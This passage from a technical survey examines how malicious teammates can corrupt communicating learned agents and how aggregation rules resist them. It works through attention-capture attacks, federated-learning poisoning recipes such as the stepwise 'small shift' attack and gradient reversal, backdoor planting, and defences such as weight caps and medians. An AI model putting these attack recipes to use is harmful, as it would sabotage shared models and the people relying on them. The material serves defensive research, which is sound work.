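The score term hardly helped on the last model, where the ordinary attack was already strong. A rival method that maximized the weights after the softmax left the smaller ViT-B at 17.5%, which fits the explanation about small gradients. In an object detector, a corner patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut the detection score from 54.4 to 2.1, even though the score excluded objects that mostly overlapped the patch. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a later defence for vision transformers, also attributes the strength of such patches to the attention they draw.

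A malicious teammate can attack more easily than the image attacker because it writes its key directly instead of searching for pixels that produce it. However, TarMAC's keys are short. A team that has withstood only ordinary gradient attacks may still be easy to capture, so a test should include an attack on the attention scores.

One input can capture so much attention that the others no longer affect the model's choice. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, give an algorithm that can prove this for a fixed piece of text and a one-layer transformer. It bounds how far the model's output scores can move over all possible remaining text, and checks that this bound is less than half the lead of the top score. The same reasoning applies to a receiver. If a malicious sender holds 97.4% of the weight and values have length at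 most 1, new values from the other four senders can move the result by at most 2 × 0.026 = 0.052. If a shift of that size is too small to change the receiver's best action, the receiver will take the same action whatever values the honest teammates send.

### Normalized keys

One way to limit the score advantage is to divide the query and the key by their lengths. The score is then λ times the cosine of the angle between them, where λ is a multiplier (its inverse is the temperature). Scores lie between −λ and λ, so no sender can lead another by more than 2λ, and the largest possible weight is

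1 / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−2λ))

The length of the key no longer matters. Designers of image models adopted this rule for other reasons. In *Swin Transformer V2* (2021), combining it with a change in where the network normalizes its activations made training more stable and raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points. *S2LIC* (2024), an image compression system, uses it because a few pairs of pixels dominated some attention maps in larger models.

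The multipliers in such models are too large to stop an attacker. S2LIC keeps the temperature above 0.01, which allows a λ of up to 100. In *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024), the learned multipliers typically ended up between 5 and 50. With a multiplier of 5 and honest keys at right angles to the query, a malicious sender whose key points exactly along the query has an advantage of 5 and takes 97.4% of the weight among five senders. *TransNeXt* (2023) multiplies the cosine by τ log n, with τ starting at 1/0.24, so the multiplier for five senders starts at about 6.7 with natural logarithms.

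A small enough λ does limit each sender's weight. With five senders, λ must be at most 0.27 to keep every weight below 0.3. But an honest sender whose key matches the query perfectly then gets only 25% when the other keys are at right angles to the query, so the attention is barely different from an average.

### Attention that discounts outlying values

Other methods leave the scores alone and reduce the influence of values that disagree with the rest. The result of attention is the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the values. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with M-estimators like those in the previous section, multiplying each value's attention weight by its M-estimator weight. The version that performed best for several models ignores values beyond a cutoff distance. Three rounds of reweighting are usually enough, and the model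 doesn't need retraining.

This raised a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 1.8% to 48.1% under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255, and lowered it by 0.3 points when there was no attack. It also helped a graph attention network, whose nodes merge vectors from their neighbours much as agents do. Accuracy there rose from 56.7% to 66.5% when the number of links the attacker could change was up to 40% of the number in the graph.

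These attackers were not trying to capture the attention weights. If one sender already holds 97.4% of the weight, the method's starting point is almost equal to that sender's value, so the method treats the honest values as outliers. The weighted geometric median has the same problem, because it equals any message with more than half the weight. Capping each sender's weight below 1/(2f) keeps f malicious senders from reaching half the total.

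*The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) and *Robust Filter Attention* (2025) build the discount into the attention weights, so a message's weight falls toward zero as the message gets farther from the current estimate. Sending a longer vector then doesn't help the attacker, but a vector close to the estimate still gets a high weight.

### Capping the weight

A weight cap c limits each sender's weight directly. Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins (2018), in *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, tested a rule of this kind called constrained softmax. It chooses the weights closest to the ordinary softmax weights, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, such that none exceeds its limit. With the same cap for everyone, this amounts to three steps:

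1. Compute the softmax weights and reduce any weight above c to c.
2. Multiply the other weights by a common factor so that the total is 1 again.
3. If this pushes another weight above c, repeat.

With c = 0.3, the 97.4% in the opening example becomes 30%, and the other four senders get 17.5% each.

To find out how much damage a malicious sender can still do, suppose that the receiver clips all values to length R, and compare any two messages the sender could send. Say they earn it weights α and α′, with α the larger. The common factor changes all the other weights in the same direction, so the other senders together have α − α′ less weight in the first case. The two results can therefore differ by at most αR from the first value, α′R from the second, and (α − α′)R from the honest values, which adds up to 2αR. Since α is at most c,

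change caused by one sender ≤ 2cR

For c = 0.3 and R = 1, the limit is 0.6. Applying the same argument to the total weight of f colluding senders gives a limit of 2fcR, capped at 2R. The limit doesn't depend on the message length or the spread of the honest messages.

In the running example, suppose R is 1.2 and the malicious sender sends −1.2 with a score advantage of 5. Plain attention gives −1.14 and capped attention gives 0.375, while the honest average is 1.05. The capped result is therefore off by 0.675, close to the limit of 0.72. The plain average of clipped messages in the previous section was closer to the honest average, at 0.6.

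The change in the result can exceed 2cR if the receiver divides the surplus equally instead of in proportion. Suppose three honest senders send 1 with weights of 0.3 each, and a fourth sends −1 with a weight of 0.1, so that the result is 0.8 while the malicious sender has no weight. If the malicious sender now sends −1 with an enormous score, it gets a weight of 0.3 and each honest sender gets 0.175. The result falls to 0.05, a change of 0.75, which is more than 2cR because equal sharing also flattens the weights of the honest senders. With proportional sharing, the result is 0.26, a change of 0.54.

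The cap is useless without clipped values, since an unlimited value can move the result any distance at any weight above zero.

### Caps below 1/n

With n senders, a cap c on each weight can't be below 1/n, because the weights must total 1 and can add up to at most nc. At exactly 1/n, every sender gets the same weight and attention becomes an average. A cap of 0.3 works for five senders, but if messages get lost and only three arrive, their weights can't add up to more than 0.9.

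Malaviya and colleagues faced the same problem in translation and added an extra "sink" token with no limit on its weight. An agent could use its own state as the sink. If the sink has its own score and takes part in the proportional sharing, the limit of 2cR still holds for any c, provided that the state's vector also has length at most R. But the sink should not receive the whole surplus. If it did, a malicious sender with a score advantage of 5 would get a weight of 0.3, the receiver's own state about 0.67, and the four honest teammates less than 0.03 between them.

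*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) analyses a softmax with a null option, or sink, which lets the total weight on real inputs fall when all their scores are low. The sink alone doesn't cap the weight of any one sender. If it has the same score as each of the four honest senders, a fifth sender whose score is 5 higher still gets 96.7% of the weight.

The receiver could also give each sender a weight of c times a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that sender's score. No sender could then lower another's weight, and each could move the result by at most 2cR. The size of the result would vary with the number of high-scoring senders, as a sum does, so the policy would have to train with this weighting.

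### Several heads and several rounds

Many attention layers have several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, and join their outputs into one vector. If each of H heads caps each sender's weight at c and clips values to norm R, one sender can move the joined vector by up to 2cR√H, which is 1.2 for four heads with c = 0.3 and R = 1. Clipping each head's values to R/√H instead lowers the limit to 2cR, the same as for a single head with values clipped to R.

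The cap must apply to each head separately. With four heads, a sender could take all the weight in one head and none in the others, and its average weight would be only 25%. If that head carries the warnings about hidden cars, capturing it is enough for the attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack to combine the heads' scores in a way that favours capturing a few heads completely over making small gains in all of them.

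With several rounds of communication, malicious content also arrives through honest teammates. After one round, up to a share c of every honest agent's state can come from the malicious sender. In the next round a receiver takes a share c directly and c(1 − c) through the others. If each round is a simple weighted average and the scores among honest agents stay the same, the malicious share after T rounds is at most

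1 − (1 − c)ᵀ

For c = 0.3 this is 51% after two rounds and 66% after three. Real systems can do worse because the networks between rounds may amplify an error and corrupted honest agents may change their own keys and queries.

| Cap, five senders, R = 1 | Limit for one malicious sender | Limit for two | Malicious share after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (average) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 51% |
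| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 75% |
| No cap | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |

### When one teammate deserves the attention

Attention is useful because it can single out the right teammate, as in TarMAC's search task. With a cap of 0.3 and no sink, 70% of the weight must go to teammates with nothing relevant to report. Suppose their values vary independently with standard deviation σ. Among five senders, a scout whose score is 5 above the others' gets 97.4% of the weight without the cap, and the other four add noise of 0.013σ. With the cap, the scout gets 30% and the noise rises to 0.35σ, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio more than 80 times worse. A sink with a score 3 above the irrelevant teammates' would cut that noise to 0.06σ. The sink holds the receiver's own state, which adds no noise because the receiver already knows it.

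The cap also protects the scout. Under plain softmax, a malicious sender with a score 5 above the scout's reduces the scout's weight to 0.7%. Under the cap, the scout and the malicious sender each get 30%.

A false scout gets 0.3 as well, so the receiver still needs 2f + 1 witnesses to a fact. If f of them are malicious and send 0 with high scores, while the f + 1 honest witnesses send 1 and also reach the cap, the result is (f + 1)c. When f malicious senders invent a target, they can produce at most fc. A threshold between the two separates the cases, but all 2f + 1 witnesses can reach the cap together only if c is at most 1/(2f + 1), which suggests that value as an upper limit for c. For one malicious sender, the limit is a third.

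### Tests of limited influence

There seem to be no published tests of a weight cap on communicating agents. The experiments of Malaviya and colleagues give some idea of how limiting attention affects translation quality when there is no attacker. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of agreement with reference translations, constrained softmax scored 29.39 against 29.51 for ordinary softmax on German, 20.71 against 20.36 on Japanese, and 29.39 against 29.67 on Romanian. These differences are small, but constrained softmax limited the total attention a word received over the whole sentence. A word could still take all the weight at a single step, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a cap of 0.3.

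Such a budget for teammates would limit a malicious sender's total influence across an episode. However, the sender could save its budget for the moment when a car has to brake, and an honest scout might have used up its own by then.

They also tested sparsemax, which can give low-scoring words a weight of exactly zero. Without a cap, sparsemax would be easier for one sender to capture than softmax, because when all the other scores are equal, a score 1 higher than the others takes the entire weight.

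The closest evidence for communicating agents is about which agents exchange messages, not how a receiver weights them. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the messages between each pair of agents under two learned communication methods, T2MAC and I2C. With T2MAC, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication. Their remedy, DMAC, trains an adversary to cut channels. The adversary gets a higher reward when the team's reward falls and when it cuts fewer channels, so it learns to target the channels the team depends on. DMAC then retrains the communication policy while the adversary cuts those channels.

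DMAC was compared with the certified sampling policy described earlier and with a filter from Xue and colleagues designed to detect and repair false messages. The learned attack is trained to produce false messages that minimize the team's reward.

| Win rate with T2MAC | StarCraft, no attack | StarCraft, learned attack | Traffic junction, no attack | Traffic junction, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
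| No defence | 81.2% | 27.8% | 91.7% | 45.8% |
| Certified sampling | 82.2% | 37.6% | 91.9% | 50.8% |
| Filter of Xue and colleagues | 80.9% | 33.2% | 90.8% | 47.4% |
| DMAC | 83.7% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 70.4% |

The gains under attack are large, and they are similar for I2C and for two other tasks, but it is less clear that they come from spreading the communication. In StarCraft, the standard deviation of traffic across channels fell from 14.0 to 9.0, but traffic on the busiest channel fell only from 47.3 to 42.5. Practice with missing messages may have taught the agents to rely less on messages in general. DMAC also doesn't limit the effect of one false message, and the retrained StarCraft team's win rate still fell by 23 points under the learned attack.

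## Federated-learning experiments with attacks inside the honest range

Many early tests of robust aggregation used crude attackers that sent noise, reversed gradients scaled up enormously, or gradients computed from flipped labels. In 2019 two groups showed that an attacker can do more damage by keeping its numbers close to the honest ones. Their attacks have since become standard tests in federated learning, and a careful malicious teammate might try something similar.

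### A small shift in every number

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, assumed that the honest values in each coordinate follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A false value then looks ordinary as long as some honest values lie farther out. The attack looks for the largest shift at which the false value can still become the median:

1. Estimate μ and σ in each coordinate.
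2. Work out how many honest workers must lie beyond the false value, s = n/2 + 1 (rounded down) − f. Together with the f malicious workers, they form a majority.
3. Find the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.
4. Have every malicious worker send μ − zσ in every coordinate. Sending μ + zσ works equally well.

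In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are malicious, so they need s = 26 − 24 = 2 honest workers to reach a majority. The share is then 48/50 = 0.96, and z is 1.75. With 12 malicious workers, s is 14, the share is 36/50 = 0.72, and z falls to 0.58. With five teammates, one of them malicious, s is 3 − 1 = 2, the share is 3/5 = 0.6, and z is 0.25.

The share in the formula should be (n − f − s)/(n − f), because only the n − f honest workers can lie beyond the false value. A reviewer gave this version in the published NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), and *Byzantines can also Learn from History* also uses it. For normally distributed honest values, the table compares both formulas with the average position of the honest value that sets the limit, the s-th from the end.

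| Malicious senders | s | z, original formula | z, honest workers only | Average position of the limiting honest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 | 1.54σ |
| 12 of 50 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.37σ |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.85σ |
| 1 of 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30σ |

The corrected formula is closer for 50 workers. The original is closer for five teammates, but only by luck, because neither formula is meant for three or four honest values.

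In a small team, the error the attack can cause depends on where the few honest values fall. In the running example, the honest messages of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.11. With z = 0.25, the malicious sender sends 1.02, which becomes the median and causes an error of 0.03. Sending 1.0 would cause an error of 0.05, but the sender would have to know the honest values to choose that number.

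Estimating μ and σ is also harder. The attack's main advantage was that malicious workers don't need to see anyone else's data, because they can compute honest gradients themselves and use those as a sample. Twelve workers give a usable sample, but a single malicious agent has only one honest message, which isn't enough to estimate the spread. It would have to use the messages it receives from its teammates, which are one step old if all agents send at the same moment.

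### Results on trained models

Baruch and colleagues split the training data among 51 workers, 12 of them malicious. They trained a network with about 80,000 parameters to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and one with about a million to classify images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Without an attack, the first network reached 96.1% accuracy and the second 59.6%.

To find out how large a shift has to be, they first shifted the parameters from all the workers and used no defence.

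| Shift, in honest standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

Half a standard deviation, repeated in every round, was enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, 20% of the workers sent values one standard deviation from the mean. Accuracy fell by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative drops, since the original accuracy was below 66%, so the final accuracies were about 43%, 33%, 29% and 20%, respectively. The paper's headline claim, that 20% of workers can cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by 50%, refers to the defended models, all of which did worse than plain averaging. Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of workers malicious.

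The average did best because it dilutes the shift. If the false value becomes the median, the median moves by zσ, while the average moves by only (f/n)zσ. On MNIST, where 24% of the workers shifted their values by 1.5σ, the average moved by 0.36σ. Krum did worst because it can select a false vector. For long vectors with independent coordinates, the squared distance is about 2dσ² between two honest vectors and about (1 + z²)dσ² between a false vector and an honest one, so the false vector is closer when z is below 1. The same holds for five teammates with one malicious, so a malicious sender with a good estimate of the honest average can usually get Krum to select its message.

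The experiments used larger shifts than the formula allows. For 12 malicious workers out of 51, the formula gives z = 0.60, but the MNIST test used 1.5. The justification for 1.5 was the paper's example with 24 malicious workers. The larger shift weakens the claim that the false values were hidden, but it doesn't change the measured damage. A more extreme false value moves the median and the ordinary trimmed mean at least as far, so an attacker gains nothing against them by staying inside the honest range. In the running example, −100 and 1.0 both move the median to 1.0. Staying close helps against rules that judge vectors by distance, such as Krum, against anyone who looks for outliers, and against this paper's variant of the trimmed mean, which averages the n − 2f values nearest the median.

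A shift of 0.2σ was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern of bright pixels in the corner of an image. With the trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 81% to 95% of the marked images, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52% and 56%. With plain averaging, the model gave the attacker's answer for only 7.3% of the marked images. But averaging isn't reliably safe, since a model trained with it learned the backdoor completely in an MNIST test with stronger settings.

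One of the three NeurIPS reviewers objected that the experiments covered only three models on small datasets, all trained with one fixed setup. Another asked whether the 12 malicious workers had seen the honest workers' data, because the claim that they don't need to see it depends on the answer. The conference abstract of *A Little Is Enough* adds CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, and reports a 50% loss of accuracy on all three datasets with fewer than 25% of workers colluding.

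### Reversing the average

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argue in *Fall of Empires* that bounding the distance between the merged gradient and the true one doesn't ensure that training makes progress. Progress depends on the inner product of the two, the sum of the products of their coordinates. If it is negative, the step increases the loss. Near the end of training the true gradient is close to zero while the noise in honest gradients remains, so an error no larger than the honest spread can reverse the merged gradient's direction.

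In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which lies within the honest range, as the proofs guarantee, but has the opposite sign from the honest mean.

Their attack sends the honest average multiplied by a negative number. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* puts both attacks into one formula, in which every malicious worker sends

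honest average + ζa

where ζ sets the strength of the attack. For the small shift, a is minus the standard deviation in each coordinate. For the inner-product attack, a is minus the honest average, so ζ = 1.1 means sending −0.1 times the average.

The best size for the reversed vector depends on the aggregator. A large vector works against the median because it places every false value on the far side of the honest ones, but the vector must be small to work against Krum, so that it sits close to the honest group. Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and repeated each test ten times. With 12 malicious workers, the median failed at multiples of −0.1 and −10, and training stalled even when the malicious workers sent zeros. With 11 malicious workers, Krum failed at small multiples and at −1, but withstood −10. This explains why Krum had passed an earlier test that used very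 long reversed gradients.

These tests put the malicious share at 48% and 44%, close to the most that each rule can tolerate in theory. The theorem for the median covers only the extreme case n = 2f + 1, where the attack can succeed if the average in every coordinate is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). That bound is 0.29σ for 25 workers and 0.71σ for five workers with two malicious. The running example does not meet this condition, because its average is more than nine standard deviations from zero. A malicious sender that sends −0.1 times the average there moves the mean from 1.05 to 0.82, while the median stays at 1.0. When honest messages agree, the median therefore resists this attack better than the mean, though the mean does better against the small shift.

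| Attack | Malicious share | Defeated | Held up better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, 1σ, CIFAR-10 | 20% | Krum, Bulyan, and to a lesser extent the trimmed mean | Plain average |
| Inner product, multiples of −0.1 and −10 | 48% | Median | Not compared under attack |
| Inner product, small multiple | 44% | Krum | Not compared under attack |

### Defences tested in 2026

In newer tests, plain averaging still beats most robust rules against the small shift. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 with data split unevenly across ten clients, three of them malicious. The table shows final accuracy averaged over five runs. Multi-Krum averages several of Krum's highest-ranked vectors, and FedTether is the paper's new defence.

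| Rule | Small shift | Each attacker reverses its own update | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| Geometric median | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

The median did much better against wild noise than against the small shift. Noise points in a new direction each round, so its effects on the median partly cancel over time. The trimmed mean collapsed under noise, probably because this version dropped fewer than three values at each end. Dropping at least three would have kept the result in the honest range. Part of the median's loss under the small shift may come from the uneven data, which hurt the median in earlier tests without attackers. But the losses grew with the number of attackers. With four malicious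 clients out of ten, accuracy fell to 31.8% for the median and 14.8% for Multi-Krum, against 56.6% for FedTether.

FedTether measures each vector's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and compares it with how much these distances usually vary. Vectors within a tolerance, called the dead zone, keep their full weight, and beyond it the weight falls exponentially. If every vector is within the dead zone, the result is the plain average. In the running example, FedTether removes a malicious 100 and returns 1.05, exactly the honest average. If the malicious sender sends 1.02 instead, every message keeps its full weight and the result is 1.04.

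Applied to messages, this method would ignore a lone scout. When four teammates send 0 and one sends 1, the usual variation in distance is zero, so any difference counts as extreme and the scout's weight drops to zero. FedTether's success against the small shift also depends on a weak attacker. Al-Masri's malicious clients did not coordinate, observe other updates or adapt to the defence. He argues that an attacker who stays inside the dead zone can do only limited damage, but leaves adaptive and colluding attackers to future work.

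Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, look for signs of an attack by applying lossy compression to each update and measuring how the update changes, for example how much error compression adds and how many numbers become nearly zero. Updates whose measurements differ from the majority's get less weight in a median. With 9 of 25 clients malicious, they tried six attacks, including both of the 2019 ones, on three datasets. Their method was the most accurate in 7 of the 18 combinations and within 1.7 points of the best in the others. All the clients had similar data, which the method assumes. It would probably work less well on a message of 64 numbers, because there is much less to measure than in an update with thousands.

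*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) tests a stronger inner-product attack, which tries many sizes in every round and uses the one that moves the aggregator's output farthest from the honest average. It also tests a mimic attack, in which all malicious clients copy one honest client. The copies are identical to an honest message, so no check on the vectors can tell them apart. A malicious teammate could likewise copy someone who has nothing to report, and so outvote a scout without sending any abnormal values.

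### Are messages more spread out than gradients?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two, so the answer depends on how each kind of vector arises. Averaging gradients over 50 images per worker, as Xie and colleagues did in their tests, makes the honest spread about seven times smaller than for single images. Momentum narrows it further. If the noise is independent from step to step, a running average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step has less than a quarter of the gradients' spread.

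Attacks that stay inside the honest range can do less damage when honest updates are closer together. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* tested 25 clients, five of them malicious, with similar data from a dataset of clothing images. The small shift defeated the trimmed mean and the geometric median only when training didn't use momentum. The paper also found that the attack was more effective when data was uneven across clients.

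The spread of messages can't shrink in this way, because each message reports one observation. In the running example, the standard deviation of the four honest messages is only a tenth of their average. If the honest messages are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 1.7 times their average. So messages probably give an attacker more room than gradients when agents see different things, but not always. Agents on an empty road may send nearly identical messages, and late in training, gradients are also widely spread relative to their tiny average.

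Honest messages are also less likely to follow a normal distribution, and when they don't, the formula for z can understate how far an attacker can move the result. Suppose two teammates send 1 and two send 6, for a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. With z = 0.25, the malicious sender would send 2.9, which would become the median. By sending 1, the same number two honest teammates sent, it could move the median to 1, a full standard deviation from the honest average.

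### One episode instead of thousands of steps

The small shift harms training mostly because it repeats in nearly the same direction every round. If training did nothing to correct it, a steady shift of 0.1σ per step would add up to 100σ over 1,000 steps, while independent random errors of the same size would add up to only about 3σ. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* confirmed this by reversing the sign of the shift in every round. With the trimmed mean, training then converged normally and the attack did no visible harm. Without the reversal, the shifts in consecutive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

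An attacker can repeat a shift at every step of a training run. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), for example, training on CIFAR-10 takes 3,000 steps. A deployed team's weights are fixed, so a shift that ruins a model after 3,000 training steps may not change any of the team's actions.

The direction of the shift also matters more for a fixed policy than during training, when almost any steady drift in the parameters makes the model worse. A fixed policy reacts strongly to some changes in the merged message and hardly at all to others, and the sign of a learned coordinate has no fixed meaning. With one malicious sender in five, subtracting 0.3σ from every coordinate would typically move the merged message by about 0.3σ along the one direction the policy is sensitive to. An attacker who knew that direction could choose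 the sign in each coordinate so that the errors add up, moving the message by about 1.9σ if it has 64 numbers. Reversing the average has the same weakness, because a reversed gradient always leads uphill but the reverse of "a car is coming from the left" may mean nothing to the receiver.

On the other hand, a team may not recover from a wrong action the way training can recover from a bad step. None of these experiments measured a team's return or whether an attack changed an action, and the smallest group had ten clients. They also can't show how a policy would perform if it had trained with a median or a trimmed mean from the start.

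The good results for plain averaging are the least likely to carry over to teammate messages. The small shift is designed to get past robust rules, and an attacker who knows that the receiver averages would send a huge number instead. Baruch and colleagues suggest that one malicious worker could do this while the other malicious workers send small shifts. A lone malicious teammate can't do both at once, but it can send either at any step.

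The test in which Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's parameters would be easy to repeat on a trained team. A designer could shift the merged message by 0.5 honest standard deviations, in random directions and in the most harmful ones, and measure how much the return drops. The difference between the random and worst-case drops would show how much an attacker gains from knowing the policy, and the worst-case drop would show how accurate an aggregator has to be.

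## Experiments that train agents with a median in place of the average

If a team trains with a median from the start, the encoder could learn messages that stay informative after the median is taken, and the receiver's policy could learn to interpret the result. But in each coordinate, the median passes the gradient back to only one sender.

### Which senders get the error signal

Suppose that raising one coordinate of the merged vector improves the team's result at a rate g. Each sender's share of g depends on how much its own number affects the merged value:

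- With the mean, every sender gets g/n.
- With the median of an odd number of messages, the middle sender gets all of g and the others get nothing.
- With the trimmed mean, each of the n − 2b senders whose values survive gets g/(n − 2b), and the others get nothing.

For example, let g be 2 and let five honest teammates send the values in the left column.

| Value sent | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (b = 1) |
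|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The teammate that sends the middle value changes from one coordinate to the next. In a message of 64 numbers, each of five similar teammates would send it about 13 times. Because the teammates share one encoder, every share of g adjusts the same weights, so the median doesn't weaken the signal overall. With the mean, the encoder learns from what all five teammates saw, while with the median it learns in each coordinate only from the teammate that sent the middle value. The signal is noisier with the median because it rests on one observation per coordinate instead of five.

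The median of an even number of messages depends on a convention. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of attacks on federated reinforcement learning, averages the two central values, so two senders get g/2 each. With four senders, this median equals the trimmed mean with b = 1. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) instead takes the lower of the two central values, so one sender gets all of g. If two of four teammates send 1 to report a target and the others send 0, the first convention gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. A designer who uses a library's median function should check which convention it follows.

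### Why a lone scout may never learn to report

The median discards a lone scout's report even when the scout knows how to make one. During training, the scout may also never learn to make it.

Suppose half of the episodes contain a target, and in those episodes exactly one of five teammates sees it. The receiver does better if the merged value is high when there is a target and low when there isn't, so g is +1 in episodes with a target and −1 in the others. The encoder must learn two outputs, one for "saw the target" and one for "saw nothing".

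With the mean, the scout's output gets a push of +1/5 in every episode with a target and no push in the others, or +0.1 on average. The "saw nothing" output gets +4/5 from the four other teammates when there is a target and −5/5 when there isn't, or −0.1 on average. The two outputs therefore move apart, and a message comes to show whether its sender saw a target.

The median is the value sent by a teammate who saw nothing, at least when the scout's value lies outside the range of the others' values. Training then pushes the "saw nothing" output by +1 in half the episodes and by −1 in the other half, so those pushes cancel, and the scout's output gets no push.

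Early in training, the messages are close together and almost random, so the scout's value is sometimes the median. Averaged over many coordinates, the scout then gets the same share of the training signal as with the mean, but the signal stops once it has pushed the scout's value past the next teammate's. If the other four teammates send −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, raising the scout's value from 0 raises the median until it reaches 0.01. Above that, the scout's value has no effect on the median, so it gets no signal. The policy also has little to learn from, since the scout can change the merged value by at most 0.02. With the mean, sending 1 instead of 0 changes it by 0.2.

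Reports of facts that several teammates see can still get through. With five senders, the median passes on a report that three of them make, and the trimmed mean with b = 1 passes on a weakened version of a report that two of them make. For example, from the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 it keeps 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. *FedSECA* (2024), a defence for federated learning, uses the trimmed mean rather than the median because more senders contribute to the result. A team that trains with either rule would probably learn to report mainly what several of its members can see. This fits the requirement of three witnesses when one sender is malicious, so the receiver could not have trusted the lost reports anyway. In a team without an attacker, those reports would still have been useful.

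Two workarounds seem unlikely to help the lone scout. Training could compute the merged vector with the median but pass gradients back as if the rule were a mean. The scout might then learn to send a large value, but the receiver would still get the same median and never learn to react. Training with the mean and switching to the median afterward wouldn't help either, because the median would remove the scout's reports.

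### Soft medians

A smooth replacement for the median gives every sender some weight, so every sender can get some of the training signal. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann proposed the soft medoid, the weighted average of messages described earlier, in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), partly because the ordinary median and medoid pass the signal only to the selected item. They also tried a coordinate-wise median built on soft sorting, a smooth approximation of sorting, but found it too slow for networks that merge messages repeatedly.

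*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proposes a cheaper rule, the soft median. It gives sender i a weight proportional to

exp(−cᵢ / (T√d))

where cᵢ is the distance from message i to the coordinate-wise median and T is a temperature. It needs only n distances, while the soft medoid needs the distance between every pair of messages. The factor √d offsets the growth of distances with message length, so the same T can serve short and long messages. As T falls to 0, the result approaches the message closest to the coordinate-wise median, and as T grows, it approaches the mean. At any fixed T, the breakdown point is about one half.

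The soft median helps the scout only if T is large. Suppose that four teammates send 0 and the scout sends x, in a message with one coordinate. The coordinate-wise median is 0, so the result is

x × exp(−x/T) / (4 + exp(−x/T))

The table shows how fast the result rises as x rises, which is also the share of the signal that the scout gets.

| Scout's value x | Mean | Median or trimmed mean | Soft median, T = 1 | Soft median, T = 5 |
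|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.024 | 0.06 |

At T = 1, the scout's signal is almost zero at x = 1. At x = 3 it is negative, so training would push the value back down. The result peaks at about 0.085T, when x ≈ 1.08T. The same limit applies to a malicious sender when the four honest teammates agree, so the temperature sets how much any lone sender can change the result, honest or not.

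A designer could start training at a high temperature, so that scouts learn to report while the rule is close to a mean, and then lower the temperature. But the limit of 0.085T shrinks with T, so the final policy would have to notice a very small change. This schedule is more promising for facts with several witnesses, because their reports still affect the aggregate at low temperatures.

### Vehicles that share feature maps

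The most direct test of a median between networks that exchange learned messages dates from 2021 and uses collaborative perception, a task in which cars share what their sensors detect. Each car's network turns a laser scan of its surroundings into a feature map, a grid with a vector of learned numbers in each cell, and sends it to the other cars. A receiver shifts the incoming maps into its own viewpoint, merges them with its own, and uses the result to detect other vehicles. After the shift, each cell represents the same location in every map, so a cell-by-cell median is meaningful. The messages are much longer than those in the tasks described so far. *CP-Guard+* (2025), a defence for such systems, uses maps of 32 × 32 cells with 256 numbers per cell, or 262,144 numbers in total.

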